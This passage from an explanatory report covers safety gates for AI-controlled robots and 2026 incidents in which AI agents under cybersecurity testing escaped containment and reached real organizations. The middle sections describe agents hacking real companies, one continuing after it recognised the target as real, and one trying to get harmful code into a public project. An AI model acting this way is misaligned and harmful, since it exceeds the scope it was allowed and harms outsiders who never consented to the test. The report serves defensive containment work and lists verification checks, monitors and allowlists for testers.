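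If the gates' scores are added together, approval from two gates can outweigh a refusal from the third. In the worst setting that Besanson tested, a weighted total allowed 48 of the 98 combinations of verdicts in which at least one gate had refused. The tests used ordinary programs and no AI models, so they show that this can happen but not how often it causes trouble in practice.

### A gate inside a long skill

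Robots that general-purpose AI models control directly face a similar problem, because the scene can change after a gate has approved a movement. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, use three gates:

- The *task gate* checks the instruction against current camera images before planning starts.
- The *action gate* checks each movement or skill that the planner, the AI model in control, proposes.
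- The *commit gate* pauses a long skill just before the gripper opens or the arm pours something, and checks that operation against the current scene.

If the bracket-picking arm used this system, the action gate might approve "put the bracket in the tray" while the tray is clear. If someone reaches into the tray a few seconds later, the commit gate can still keep the gripper closed.

The gates use a *decision model*, which returns a safety score instead of text. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed ten or more checks. The decision model lengthened the average simulated run for the two strongest OpenAI planners from 245 to 249 seconds.

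Zhu and colleagues ran 92 simulated tasks three times each and 13 tasks on a physical arm once each. They counted a run as harmful if it caused or nearly caused harm, for instance by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

| Planner | Harmful runs in simulation, without and with LEASH | Harmful runs on the physical arm, without and with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 of 13 → 0 |
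| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 of 13 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 of 13 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 3 of 13 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 10 of 13 → 5 |

Every planner also completed more tasks safely with LEASH, so the gates didn't reduce harm simply by stopping the robot. But with only 13 runs, all without harm, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 21 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

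It is also unclear how much the gates contributed, because LEASH gives the planner a written safety policy that the baseline lacked. In simulation, the task gate stopped only about half of the harmful instructions, and the two strongest OpenAI planners refused the rest. Zhu and colleagues did not test the policy without the gates, because they considered the extra runs too expensive.

Some of the remaining harm came from clumsy motion. Grok 4.7 struck the table and the wrist camera. A gate that approves a sensible plan doesn't prevent the arm from carrying it out badly. The commit gate covers only gripper opening and pouring, so it would miss a knife that passes too close to a hand halfway through a skill.

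Results from simulation also did not carry over to the physical arm when people were present. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks with people present in simulation. On the physical arm, neither these two models nor Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon ever safely moved a cleaver around a hand or handed over a small knife. In many runs, the models never started the movement.

### Tests that reached real organizations

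Containment matters especially when a test involves breaking into computers. In a *capture-the-flag* test, an AI agent has to find hidden data by attacking a simulated network, and it is supposed to stay inside the simulation. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models in such tests had reached the systems of real organizations.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models had gained access to the systems of three organizations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the connection open. The earliest incident was in April, and neither company noticed until July. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't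 noticed either.

Other developers reported similar cases at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) described one in which a model reached a real website. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, 2026), and a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) names the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Google confirmed three cases from May, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google had known about them since late July but did not think it had to disclose them, because the companies suffered no damage.

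Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately turned on internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project, but a human reviewer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

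| Tester or developer | Disclosed in 2026 | What the models reached | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organizations, in six runs | Unintended |
| AISI | By 4 August | 19 actions, in ten runs | Intended |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | 4 August | One website | Unintended |
| Meta | 5 August | One company | Unintended |
| Google | September | Three companies | Unintended |

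Adding up the organizations in the table would count some more than once, because models from different developers reached some of the same targets. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the name of a fictional company in one test matched a real internet domain. Irregular traces the problem to that one test scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record noted that Irregular gave no total for the incidents.

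The Irish Times also links Irregular to the July breach of Hugging Face, but OpenAI treats that as a separate incident. Anthropic says OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment in the Hugging Face case, while Anthropic's own models used a connection that was already open.

Of the 19 actions AISI reported, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the task appear unsolvable by the intended route. AISI thinks this may have encouraged them to look for other routes, although some agents with correct instructions did the same.

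### Why the models' own restraint was not enough

The three Anthropic models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, continued even after identifying the system as real in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Google says Gemini also stopped in all three of its cases.

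Newer models may be better at this, but Anthropic cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Even the models that stopped had already gained access to a real system. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions a fourth Anthropic incident, disclosed later.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. It planned closer monitoring of test records, stricter checks of outside testing firms, and an independent review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training.

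Irregular turned off the affected test, reviewed its logs and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. OpenAI announced a review of how it and its testing partners agree on a test's scope, internet access, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions.

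AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is adding finer network controls and a monitor that can block actions outside the agreed scope during a run.

### Closed and open test environments

Cutting a test environment off from the internet protects outsiders but can make the test less relevant to real use. Real attackers download tools and look things up, so a model that fails without the internet might succeed with it. AISI allowed internet access for this reason, and Irregular says some scenarios are less realistic without it. However, access also gives the agent a way to reach people who never agreed to take part in the test.

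Even an open test may differ from deployment. AISI and Anthropic ran the models without some of the public versions' safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the results don't show how often the public versions would act this way. Telling a model that everything around it is simulated creates another difference, because the model may then treat a real system as part of the exercise.

Testers can reduce the conflict by copying the necessary tools into the closed network. If the agent needs live access, they can send all its traffic through a forwarding program that permits only listed destinations, and use the operating system's access rights to block every other route. Like the payment cap, the list can be checked exactly, so no AI judge is needed. But if the list includes a site where users can post messages, the agent can reach people through that site.

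A correct setup can also become outdated. Irregular normally checks that its fictional company names don't belong to real companies, but a real company may register a matching domain after an engineer writes the test and before it runs.

### What to verify before a test begins

Even a large number of clean runs is weak evidence of containment. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, there would be a 96 percent chance of seeing no bad runs in 1,000. One attempt to reach an outside server from the test machine would probably have exposed the open connection straight away.

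Before each test, someone other than the agent should confirm that:

1. No machine in the environment can reach a server that the testers control outside it, except through a listed path. The testers should also open the connection briefly to confirm that this check detects it.
2. The names and addresses of simulated targets don't belong to anyone real.
3. The environment contains no passwords or keys that work on real systems.
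4. The agent can solve the task by the intended route.
5. The instructions describe the internet access correctly and state which systems are in scope.
6. The developer and the testing firm have approved the same written configuration, and nobody has changed it since.
7. A harmless, deliberate breach of the rules triggers the alarm and stops the run.

The alarm should respond to a connection's destination as well as its content. Irregular points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of activity that looks suspicious but is legitimate in the test, so ordinary security software flags most of it. A connection to an unlisted address is much easier to recognize.

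The stop should also be automatic. AISI isolated its machines within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. If the forwarding program cuts off the agent's network access the first time the agent tries to reach an unlisted address, the testers can investigate before deciding whether to restore it.
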